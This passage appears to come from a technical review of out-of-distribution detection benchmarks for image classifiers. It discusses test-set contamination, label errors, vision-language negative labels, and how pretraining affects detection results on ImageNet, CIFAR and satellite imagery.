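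For all 525 classifiers, AUROC fell as severity rose and came close to chance at level 10. For the best classifier, replacing softmax confidence with ODIN, a modified softmax score, improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. The best version of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, beat 96% of the other models on average over the levels but was below the median at level 10.

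Galil and colleagues write that models rank similarly across levels, so a few levels are usually enough to choose a model. That holds for neighbouring levels, but the rank correlation between levels 0 and 10 is only 0.38. Someone who mainly expects classes very similar to the ID data should look at results for the highest levels.

These levels, like the near and far labels that Zhang and colleagues gave the ImageNet test sets, depend on how well detection works. They therefore cannot show that similar classes are harder to detect.

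### Comparing models that took different tests

One objection is that each model gets a different test. In the example, a second network might mistake dark water for forest and have an average confidence of 0.96 on lakes. If its other averages matched the first network's, its level 10 would consist of orchards and lakes instead of industrial sites and orchards, so the two networks' AUROCs at that level would be measured on different classes.

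Galil and colleagues reply that a fixed test can be less fair. The creators of ImageNet-O chose images that fooled ResNet-50 when it used softmax confidence, so ResNet-50 did worse on it than every other model Galil and colleagues tested. They also found that most OOD classes can fall at any severity level, depending on the model, so no single list of hard classes would suit all models. A few classes are hard for nearly every model. The viceroy butterfly looks so much like the monarch, an ImageNet class, that every model labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

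They also argue that scores at level 10 are comparable after all. Let Z be the hardest group of classes for model A, and K the hardest group for model B:

1. Suppose A has a higher AUROC on Z than B has on K.
2. Since Z is the hardest group for A, A's AUROC on K is at least as high as on Z.
3. A's AUROC on K is therefore higher than B's, so A is also better on the classes that B finds hardest.

A mirror image of the argument covers level 0, but the levels between have no such guarantee.

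Step 2 is the weak point because it requires Z to be the group with the lowest AUROC, while the algorithm selects the group with the highest average confidence, which can be a different group. Suppose A's confidence is 0.90 on every ID image and 0.85 on every image of class P. On class Q, it is 0.95 for half the images and 0.60 for the rest. P has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.775, so the algorithm selects P as the harder class. But A separates P perfectly from the ID images, while its AUROC on Q is 0.5. If Q is the hardest class for B, with an AUROC of 0.8, the argument would lead to the wrong conclusion that A is better on Q.

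Such reversals are probably rare with groups of 1,000 classes, since AUROC did fall with severity. Sorting the classes by AUROC instead of average confidence would prevent them, apart from sampling error. Every class contributes 50 test images, so a group's AUROC is the average of its classes' AUROCs, and the classes with the lowest values form the hardest group.

### ID objects in OOD images

A class may also reach level 10 because its label is wrong. If a supposed OOD class contains objects that the classifier was trained to recognize, a good classifier will be confident about them, and the sorting will place the class among the hardest. Galil and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing classes that include, or belong to, an ImageNet class. For example, they removed "bear" because ImageNet has "brown bear". They also removed classes whose objects often appear in the same picture as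 objects from an ImageNet class, as pool tables and pool balls do.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, who published the NINCO test set in 2023, checked 400 images from the benchmark of Galil and colleagues. After they removed every image that still contained an object from an ImageNet class, 212 were left.

Such images lower the score of a detector that works correctly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 "OOD" images show ID objects and a perfect detector scores them like other ID images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it accepts 95 of the 100, so its FPR95 is 0.095 instead of 0. In pairs with an ID image, those 100 images have the higher OOD score only half the time, so AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. In general, if a share c of the OOD set consists of such images and the detector's true scores are A and F,

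measured AUROC = (1 − c) × A + c × 0.5

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) × F + c × 0.95

If 100 of the 1,000 images labelled out-of-distribution are actually in-distribution, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 and a true FPR95 of 0.30 would have a measured AUROC of 0.86 and a measured FPR95 of 0.365. Better detectors lose more AUROC. A detector that responds to an image's source instead of its content could flag all 1,000 images and get a perfect score, ranking above a detector that correctly leaves the 100 mislabelled images unflagged.

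Krumpl and colleagues describe two kinds of contamination in the older ImageNet tests. An OOD class may overlap with an ID class, as "hayfield" does with "hay", or an ID object may appear by chance in an OOD image, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. The NINCO team sampled 400 images from each of 11 popular OOD sets and looked for ID objects. They removed 38% of the 4,400 images, leaving 2,715. NINCO contains 5,879 inspected images in 64 classes.

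Rozumnyi and colleagues measured the effect of cleaning with EVA02-L, a large network with the highest ImageNet accuracy in their comparison. Averaged over the 11 sets, its FPR95 was 0.226 on the full sets and 0.122 on the cleaned samples. For a set of species photographs, FPR95 fell from 0.402 to 0.151. These figures use the best of 21 detectors for each set, and picking the best on a few hundred images makes the cleaned scores look slightly too good.

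The contamination formula overstates the rise in FPR95 when the ID object fills only a small part of the image. In the sample from Places, a collection of scenes, 62% of the images contained an ImageNet object. FPR95 was 0.092 after cleaning, so the formula predicts 0.62 for the full set, but the measured value was 0.253. That would mean the detector accepted only about 35% of the contaminated images, compared with 95% of the ID data. This estimate is rough because the best detector on the cleaned set was not the best on the full set.

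### Turning label errors into a test

ID data also contain label errors, which Rozumnyi and colleagues used to build Fi-ImageNet-1k. They started with 2,597 images from ImageNet's validation set that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators independently examined each image, along with a description from a language model, the results of a reverse image search, the original label and two lists of similar ImageNet classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree.

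They accepted 655 images as OOD, and these show 522 different things. Another 962 images contained an ImageNet object, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 images that the earlier project had marked as belonging to no ImageNet class, 197 contained a valid ID object. Checking labels therefore takes considerable effort even after experts have looked at the images.

More than half of the 655 images show a close relative of their original class, such as a tayra (a South American mammal) labelled "weasel". Others have a looser connection, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool". Because the images were collected in the same way as the ID data, a detector cannot rely much on differences in style or camera.

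The table compares Fi-ImageNet-1k with older tests, again using the best of 21 detectors for each one. ImageNet-OOD is another set whose creators inspected every image, while IN1k-OOD is an older set that still contains in-distribution objects.

| Test OOD set | Images | FPR95, EVA02-L | AUROC, EVA02-L | FPR95, average of eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.998 | 0.050 |
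| NINCO | 5,879 | 0.169 | 0.967 | 0.279 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 0.188 | 0.962 | 0.366 |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 0.482 | 0.833 | 0.556 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 0.650 | 0.842 | 0.697 |

EVA02-L's FPR95 is 3.8 times as high on Fi-ImageNet-1k as on NINCO. The ratio for the average of eight networks is 2.5, mainly because the weaker networks did worse on NINCO. Measured by AUROC, IN1k-OOD is slightly harder than Fi-ImageNet-1k for EVA02-L. The small number of images matters little here, since the standard error of the 0.650 is about 0.02.

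Testing 22 more classifiers did not produce a better result. The lowest FPR95 among all 30 was 0.644, from DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters. But these images are hard partly because they were selected from ones that people had already mistaken for an ID class. They represent the most confusing OOD images, and a typical user would also meet easier ones.

ImageNet's training images were collected in a similar way, so some of those labelled "weasel" probably show tayras. It would be reasonable for a network trained on them to classify another tayra as ID. Counting these training errors would show how many of the 655 images are really unlike what the networks learned.

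### Label errors at strict thresholds

Krumpl and colleagues recommend reporting FPR99, the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when it accepts 99% of ID images. FPR95 uses a 95% threshold, which few operators would choose because a food sorter that throws away 5% of good food is usually unacceptable. On the near-OOD images of ICONIC-444, GRAM's false positive rate rises from 0.357 at the 95% threshold to 0.546 at 99%.

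A strict threshold requires ID data that contains almost no OOD images. Suppose an evaluator used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images as ID data, including the 655 that are OOD. A perfect detector would give those 655 the highest OOD scores, but to accept 99% of the 50,000 images, it would still have to accept at least 155 of the 655, or 24%. On a test set of similar OOD images, its FPR99 would therefore be about 0.24, although its FPR95 would be 0.

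ICONIC-444 is clean enough for FPR99 to be useful. People who had not collected or cleaned the data inspected 63,936 images and found 25 unexpected objects, an error rate of about 0.04%. They could not have caught every mistake, because nobody on the team could tell the wheat varieties apart by eye. For those classes, the researchers relied on the growers' quality controls.

### Adding the names of similar classes

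Some networks can compare an image with any list of names, which offers another way to detect close relatives of ID classes. Vision-language models such as CLIP measure how well an image matches a phrase. A method called NegLabel adds names of things outside the ID data, known as negative labels, and computes

ID score = S_ID / (S_ID + S_neg)

where S_ID and S_neg are the image's total similarity to the ID names and to the negative labels. If a picture of a tayra has an S_ID of 6, mostly from "weasel", and an S_neg of 2, the ID score is 0.75. Adding "tayra" to the negative labels, with a similarity of 10, lowers it to 0.33.

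Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists with eight vision-language models. The table gives the average FPR95.

| Negative labels | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | Plants from iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 WordNet terms unlike the ID classes | 0.746 | 0.449 | 0.012 |
| About 19,600 lookalikes suggested by GPT-5.4 | 0.586 | 0.504 | 0.404 |
| Both lists | 0.588 | 0.407 | 0.052 |
| Correct names of the test images | 0.138 | 0.053 | – |

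With the correct names, the models separated most of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images from the ID data, so their features contain the necessary information. But users cannot know those names in advance. Without them, the lowest FPR95 was 0.512, from SigLIP2-g with both lists.

The negative labels work much like a training OOD set made of words instead of images, and they have the same limitation. Lookalikes helped most on the images closest to the ID classes but did far worse than the WordNet terms on plants, which most of the lookalikes do not resemble. Someone who chose a list only by its score on Fi-ImageNet-1k would pick the lookalikes and accept 40% of the plants as ID, compared with about 1% using the WordNet terms.

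## What counts as held out when the model was pretrained on other data

Pretraining is a first round of training on a large, general collection, before fine-tuning on the classes a user needs. A class, band or region withheld from fine-tuning may have been common in the pretraining data, though evaluators usually treat it as unfamiliar to the model. Vision-language models could separate most of the lookalikes in Fi-ImageNet-1k once they had the correct names, probably because their pretraining had already covered such animals and objects.

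For example, in the band splits of Gawlikowski and colleagues, the networks for aerial images started from ImageNet weights, so they had processed the red, green and blue channels of over a million photographs before learning to classify scenes from a single channel.

### Labels, images and names

Suppose an evaluator withholds lakes from EuroSAT. Pretraining could have covered lakes in three ways:

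- **Labels.** The pretraining data had a class for lakes, so the network learned to tell them from other things.
- **Images without labels.** The data included lakes, and the network learned to describe them, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Nothing taught it that lakes form a class.
- **Names in text.** The data paired images with captions that mention lakes, so the network can match a picture of a lake to the word.

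Most held-out regions and bands appear in the pretraining data without labels. A network pretrained on unlabelled Sentinel-2 images from around the world has already processed images from both the training and held-out regions of any regional split, and usually most of the bands too.

### The jump on CIFAR-100

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) showed in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* how much a pretrained network can change a near-OOD result. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the best earlier AUROC was about 0.85. They fine-tuned vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, that had been pretrained on the labelled images of ImageNet-21k. The best of these models reached 0.96.

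The ten classes in CIFAR-10 are aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Fort and colleagues do not report checking whether ImageNet-21k contains these classes, but its thousands of categories cover all ten, often in many varieties. The CIFAR-10 photographs come from another source and are only 32 pixels wide, so the test images were probably not in the pretraining data, even though their classes were.

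The table shows AUROC for several networks after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. BiT is a conventional convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer is neither convolutional nor a transformer.

| Network | Labels in pretraining | Accuracy | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, small | Yes | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| BiT, large | Yes | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| MLP-Mixer | Yes | 90.4% | 0.953 | 0.902 |
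| Transformer | Yes | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| Transformer, stopped early | Yes | 88.7% | 0.931 | 0.888 |
| Transformer, DINO | No | 89.0% | 0.888 | 0.813 |

Exposure to the labels cannot fully explain the result, because the small BiT had it too and scored below the earlier best. But labels did seem to help, since a network pretrained with DINO, which uses no labels, scored lower than the transformer that Fort and colleagues stopped early to match its accuracy. The two may also have been pretrained on different images. Fort and colleagues describe both as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but most public networks of DINO's kind were pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet.

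Supplying the names of the OOD classes had an even larger effect. Fort and colleagues used CLIP without fine-tuning and scored each image by its match to a list of class names. With only the names of the in-distribution classes, from CIFAR-100, AUROC was 0.695. Adding the names of the OOD classes, from CIFAR-10, raised it to 0.947. CLIP's pretraining was the same in both cases, so exposure during pretraining was of limited use without the OOD class names.

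### Contamination or the purpose of pretraining

The jump to 0.96 may be due to contamination of the test. The hardest CIFAR-10 images for the fine-tuned transformer included cars and trucks that resemble the buses and streetcars of CIFAR-100. ImageNet-21k has labels for all of these vehicles, so pretraining directly trained the network on the distinctions that the test was supposed to measure. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the network can detect a kind of object absent from both the pretraining and fine-tuning data.

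The other reading is that pretraining is meant to provide such knowledge. The network will be deployed with the same pretraining, and many of the objects in its images will be outside the user's classes but common in large image collections. A test that excluded everything in the pretraining data would underestimate how well the network handles such objects.

Both readings can be right because they apply to different inputs. As with near-OOD and far-OOD results, users should weight the scores on covered and uncovered classes by how often they expect to encounter each kind.

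Fort and colleagues could have measured the effect of exposure by pretraining again without the ImageNet-21k classes that match CIFAR-10. Removing the same number of unrelated images in a second run would show how much of any drop came from having less data.

Their experiment with bacteria comes closer to a clean test. The ID data were DNA sequences from ten classes discovered before 2011, and the test OOD set held sequences from 60 classes discovered after 2016. A transformer was pretrained on unlabelled sequences from the ID classes and from 60 other classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. With the Mahalanobis distance, it reached an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.648 for a convolutional network without pretraining. The test classes were absent from pretraining, so exposure to them cannot explain the gain, although the change of architecture may explain part of it.

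### When familiar images are harder to detect

Exposure can also make detection worse. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer on the ID classes. They then tested detection on unused ImageNet photographs, which closely resemble the pretraining data. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-100 as ID data. MoCo v2, like DINO, learns without labels.

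| Network and pretraining | CIFAR-10, softmax | ImageNet photographs, softmax | ImageNet photographs, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 0.739 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 0.692 | 0.492 | 1.000 |
| Small transformer, labels | 0.757 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Small transformer, DINO | 0.733 | 0.566 | 1.000 |

When softmax confidence was used as the detection score, networks pretrained with labels detected the ImageNet photographs better than CIFAR-10, while the other two came close to chance. Miyai and colleagues explain that pretraining with labels pulls images of a class together, so an unknown class forms a compact group outside the regions of the in-distribution classes. Without labels, images of an unknown class are more scattered, and some land inside those regions.

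They conclude that a distance score on the unchanged features solves the problem, but the perfect scores are probably partly due to image quality. The CIFAR images are enlarged from 32 pixels to 224 and look blurred, whereas the ImageNet photographs are sharp. When the ID data was Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs, the nearest-neighbour AUROC for MoCo v2 was 0.964. Softmax confidence gave an AUROC of 0.854 for MoCo v2 and 0.975 for the network pretrained with labels, so the disadvantage of pretraining without labels does not depend on blurred ID images.

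Pretraining with captions did not prevent it either. Miyai and colleagues also trained a last layer on CLIP's image features alone. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, this model's AUROC on the ImageNet photographs was 0.680, compared with 0.934 for a transformer of the same design pretrained with labels.

### Image-text detectors on satellite images

OpenEarthSensing compares both kinds of network on classes withheld from one satellite source. For the image-text detectors, Xiang and colleagues used GeoRSCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to satellite and aerial images. The simplest of these detectors, MCM, needs no training images. It applies a softmax to an image's similarities with the in-distribution class names and takes the largest value.

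Methods that relied on pretraining alone, such as MCM, tended to do worse than the others. Adding names of things outside the ID data helped somewhat, but methods that tuned the model on ID images did better still. Tuning part of the image network worked better than tuning only the text prompts. Softmax confidence and the largest logit from an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the ID classes performed well on nearly all the image sources.

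The test showed that broad pretraining on overhead images was not a substitute for learning the boundaries of the ID classes. It did not isolate the effect of pretraining, however, because the ResNet-50 was trained on about 32,000 labelled satellite images and MCM used none.

GeoRSCLIP may even have had an advantage on the aerial images, because its pretraining data may have included some of them, from both ID and withheld classes. Xiang and colleagues drew these images from web collections including RS5M, which GeoRSCLIP's developers built to train it. *LHRS-Bot* (2024) describes RS5M as 5 million remote sensing images filtered from public datasets.

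Xiang and colleagues also used a larger GeoRSCLIP model to find the 100 images most similar to each class name, before another model and human experts checked them. This selection favours images that GeoRSCLIP scores as close matches to their class names. A fairer test would choose aerial images by a method unrelated to any of the detectors.

### RS-OOD and its test images

In *RS-OOD*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make image-text detection work with very few labelled images. They kept RemoteCLIP, another version of CLIP for overhead images, unchanged and trained only small additions to it. The labelled training data were four images from each of 15 ID classes, such as beach, bridge and harbour.

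The method compares each part of an image with two sets of learned prompts, one for ID scenes in general and one for the individual classes. It multiplies the two similarities to get a consistency value C for each part, counting only parts where the two agree. It then combines the values into a score:

OOD score = α(1 − C_max) + β(1 − C_avg) + γH

Here C_max and C_avg are the largest and average consistency, H measures how the values are spread over the image, and α, β and γ are learned weights. The model also labels more images itself and trains on the ones it is most confident about.

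Ji and colleagues want to detect small anomalies, such as an oil spill in one corner of a field. Suppose an image has 49 parts, each with a consistency of 0.72, and a spill lowers that of two parts to 0.16. C_max stays the same and C_avg falls only to 0.70, so detection would depend mostly on H.

The results with four images per class were modest:

| Test dataset | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 0.562 | 0.882 |
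| EuroSAT, colour | 0.632 | – |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 0.655 | 0.875 |
| WHU-RS19 | 0.700 | 0.815 |
| AID | 0.724 | 0.775 |

Some of the reported results conflict. Ji and colleagues give an average FPR95 of 0.884, but the average would be only 0.869 even if the value for EuroSAT were 1. They also describe "virtually no overlap" between ID and OOD scores on NWPU-RESISC45, which would mean an AUROC near 1, but the reported AUROC is 0.655.

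A larger problem is that the ID and OOD data share some categories. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this and consider strict separation unrealistic. But the overlap lowers the measured performance of detectors that recognise the shared categories, which may be one reason why several standard scores did worse than chance. On EuroSAT, for example, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.400 on its own and 0.480 when combined with RS-OOD.

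Pretraining had probably covered much of the test material too. According to *Multilingual Vision-Language Pre-training for the Remote Sensing Domain* (2024), RemoteCLIP's training data combine several caption collections, including UCM-Captions, which reuses images from a scene-classification dataset. *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (2026) lists 2,100 images for UCM-Captions, the same number as in UC Merced, so RemoteCLIP had probably been trained on many UC Merced images paired with captions.

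UC Merced nevertheless had the lowest AUROC of the five, so exposure to both images and text did not guarantee a good score. Because of the shared categories, it is impossible to tell whether exposure raised or lowered the score.

Newer methods can add another source of exposure. *Vision-informed Semantic Text Alignment for Open-set Recognition in Remote Sensing* (Gole, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes known classes using both images and captions generated by a vision-language model. An evaluator then has to check the training data of both the caption generator and the detector.

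### Satellite foundation models under shift

Geospatial foundation models are large networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images for use in many tasks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared eight of them with seven networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and one with random, untrained features. For classification, they trained a new last layer on clean images from four datasets, including So2Sat and versions of EuroSAT and NWPU-RESISC45. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

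They withheld the damaged images from fine-tuning but did not withhold any classes or regions. They measured calibration rather than OOD detection. A network is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

On clean images, networks pretrained on satellite images and those pretrained on ordinary photographs were almost equally accurate, with means of 0.847 and 0.839. Under medium cloud, expected calibration error rose to 0.400 for the satellite group and 0.241 for the photograph group. The satellite group had the larger calibration error for every type and severity of image damage, and the errors were mostly overconfidence.

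Lehmann and colleagues found a possible explanation in the features, which changed less in the satellite group when images were damaged. If the features hardly change, the last layer's confidence is unlikely to drop much. In the satellite group, about 14% of test images were confident mistakes whose features had changed more than most, compared with 6% in the other group. One satellite model, Panopticon, had stable features but the fewest such mistakes, so stability alone does not cause overconfidence.

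Detectors based on softmax confidence need confidence to fall on unfamiliar images. Under severe damage, rejecting the 10% of images with the lowest confidence no longer improved accuracy. The study does not report AUROC for separating clean from damaged images, so it does not show how well a distance score would have worked.

The images used in pretraining may explain part of the difference between the groups. Many satellite models are pretrained without cloudy images, but they also did worse under noise and blur. Pretraining on ordinary photographs often adds blur and colour changes, so those networks may have been trained on more degraded images. The groups also differ in architecture and size, and Lehmann and colleagues do not attribute the gap to pretraining data alone.

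Accuracy follows a similar pattern under real distribution shifts. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark that tested eight geospatial foundation models on withheld places, sensors and periods. Satellite pretraining made models no more robust than ImageNet pretraining or fully supervised training did, and performance fell by roughly 15% to 20% in all cases.

### How pretraining changes the ranking of detectors

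The best detector for one network may be a poor choice for another. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch and on a pretrained, fine-tuned transformer. The ID data were small photographs from sets including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The OOD data came from other collections, with images of subjects such as house numbers, textures and scenes.

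On the convolutional network, the energy score and the largest logit were among the best scores for near-OOD data, while scores based on where the ID classes lie in feature space did better on more distant data. On the transformer, most of the best scores measured how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the ID data.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate this to neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's features to cluster tightly around one point per class and align with the last layer's weights. Collapse was strong in the convolutional network and weak in the transformer. Measuring collapse helped them choose good detectors for a second type of convolutional network without any OOD data, but for fine-tuned transformers this method did about as well as choosing at random.

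The experiment changed architecture and pretraining together, so either could have altered the ranking. The main text does not name the transformer's pretraining data, which may have included textures and scenes like those in the tests. Pretraining also affected the division of the OOD sets into near, middle and far, which was based on distances in CLIP's feature space.

### What an evaluator can do

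For every withheld class, the evaluator can first record whether the pretraining data included its labels, its images, its name in captions, or none of these. This can involve searching captions for the name and its synonyms and, for satellite images, comparing coordinates and dates to see whether the same scenes occur in both the pretraining and test data. If the developers have not published their pretraining data, the right entry is "unknown", and the score is weak evidence about classes that are new to the model.

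Such records are hard to reconstruct later. Lehmann and colleagues cite an audit of 152 papers on geospatial foundation models. Most of the papers used a pretraining configuration found in no other paper, and a substantial share did not release the model's weights.

Another option is to withhold recent data, as the bacteria benchmark does. Satellites supply new images constantly, and a network cannot have processed an image taken after its pretraining data ended. However, it may still have learned a class such as lakes from older images. A new class requires something that did not exist before then or had rarely been photographed, such as a new type of installation. The ID test images should come from the same recent period, or the detector may respond to the date.

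Newly collected images, such as the food photographs of ICONIC-444, offer similar protection until someone includes them in a later pretraining set.

The third step is to train the same architecture from scratch on the same ID data. The difference in detection between the two networks shows the total benefit of pretraining, from both exposure and better general features. Accuracy also affects detection, so the result is easier to interpret when the networks are compared at equal accuracy, as Fort and colleagues did by stopping one network's training early.

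An evaluator who cannot repeat the pretraining without the withheld classes can still estimate how much exposure to them affected the results. Suppose a network trained from scratch has an AUROC of 0.80 on withheld classes that the pretraining data covered and 0.78 on those it did not, while the pretrained network has 0.95 and 0.88. Pretraining added 0.15 for the covered classes and 0.10 for the others, which suggests that exposure contributed about 0.05. This estimate assumes that pretraining would otherwise have helped both groups equally. The comparison should include several detectors, because the best detector for one network may not be the best for the other.
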